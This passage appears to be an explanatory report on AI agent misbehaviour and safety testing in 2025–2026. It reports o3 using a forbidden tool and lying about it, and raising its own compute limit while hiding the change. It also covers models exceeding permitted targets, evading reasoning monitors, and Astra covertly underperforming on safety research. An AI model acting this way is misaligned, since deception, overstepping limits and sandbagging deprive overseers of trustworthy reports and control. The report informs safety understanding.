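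In other tests, o3 misbehaved in ways that went beyond gaming a score. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told o3 not to use a certain tool. The model agreed, used the tool anyway and gave a false explanation when questioned. In another test, it raised its own computing limit from 100 units to 500 and concealed the change. Training that rewards only the result could encourage both behaviours, since the model earns no reward for keeping to a restriction. But these tests do not show that learning to cheat on code caused the model to deceive people elsewhere.

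### Agents in 2026

Later models can work for much longer and operate ordinary software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, analyse scientific data, and build a website and check that it works.

Longer tasks also give an agent more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that persisted at difficult problems and failed in ways earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused internal access to write new tests, improve training and monitor whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access.

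Some measures of control have since improved. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and Astra never did. However, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. In its safety overview, OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class, when instructed to, could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mainly on tasks requiring less reasoning. Overall, it judged Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

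In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Astra covertly did less work on safety research than on matched capabilities research, completing 10% of the graded items compared with 16%. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that this gap grew from almost zero during reinforcement learning.
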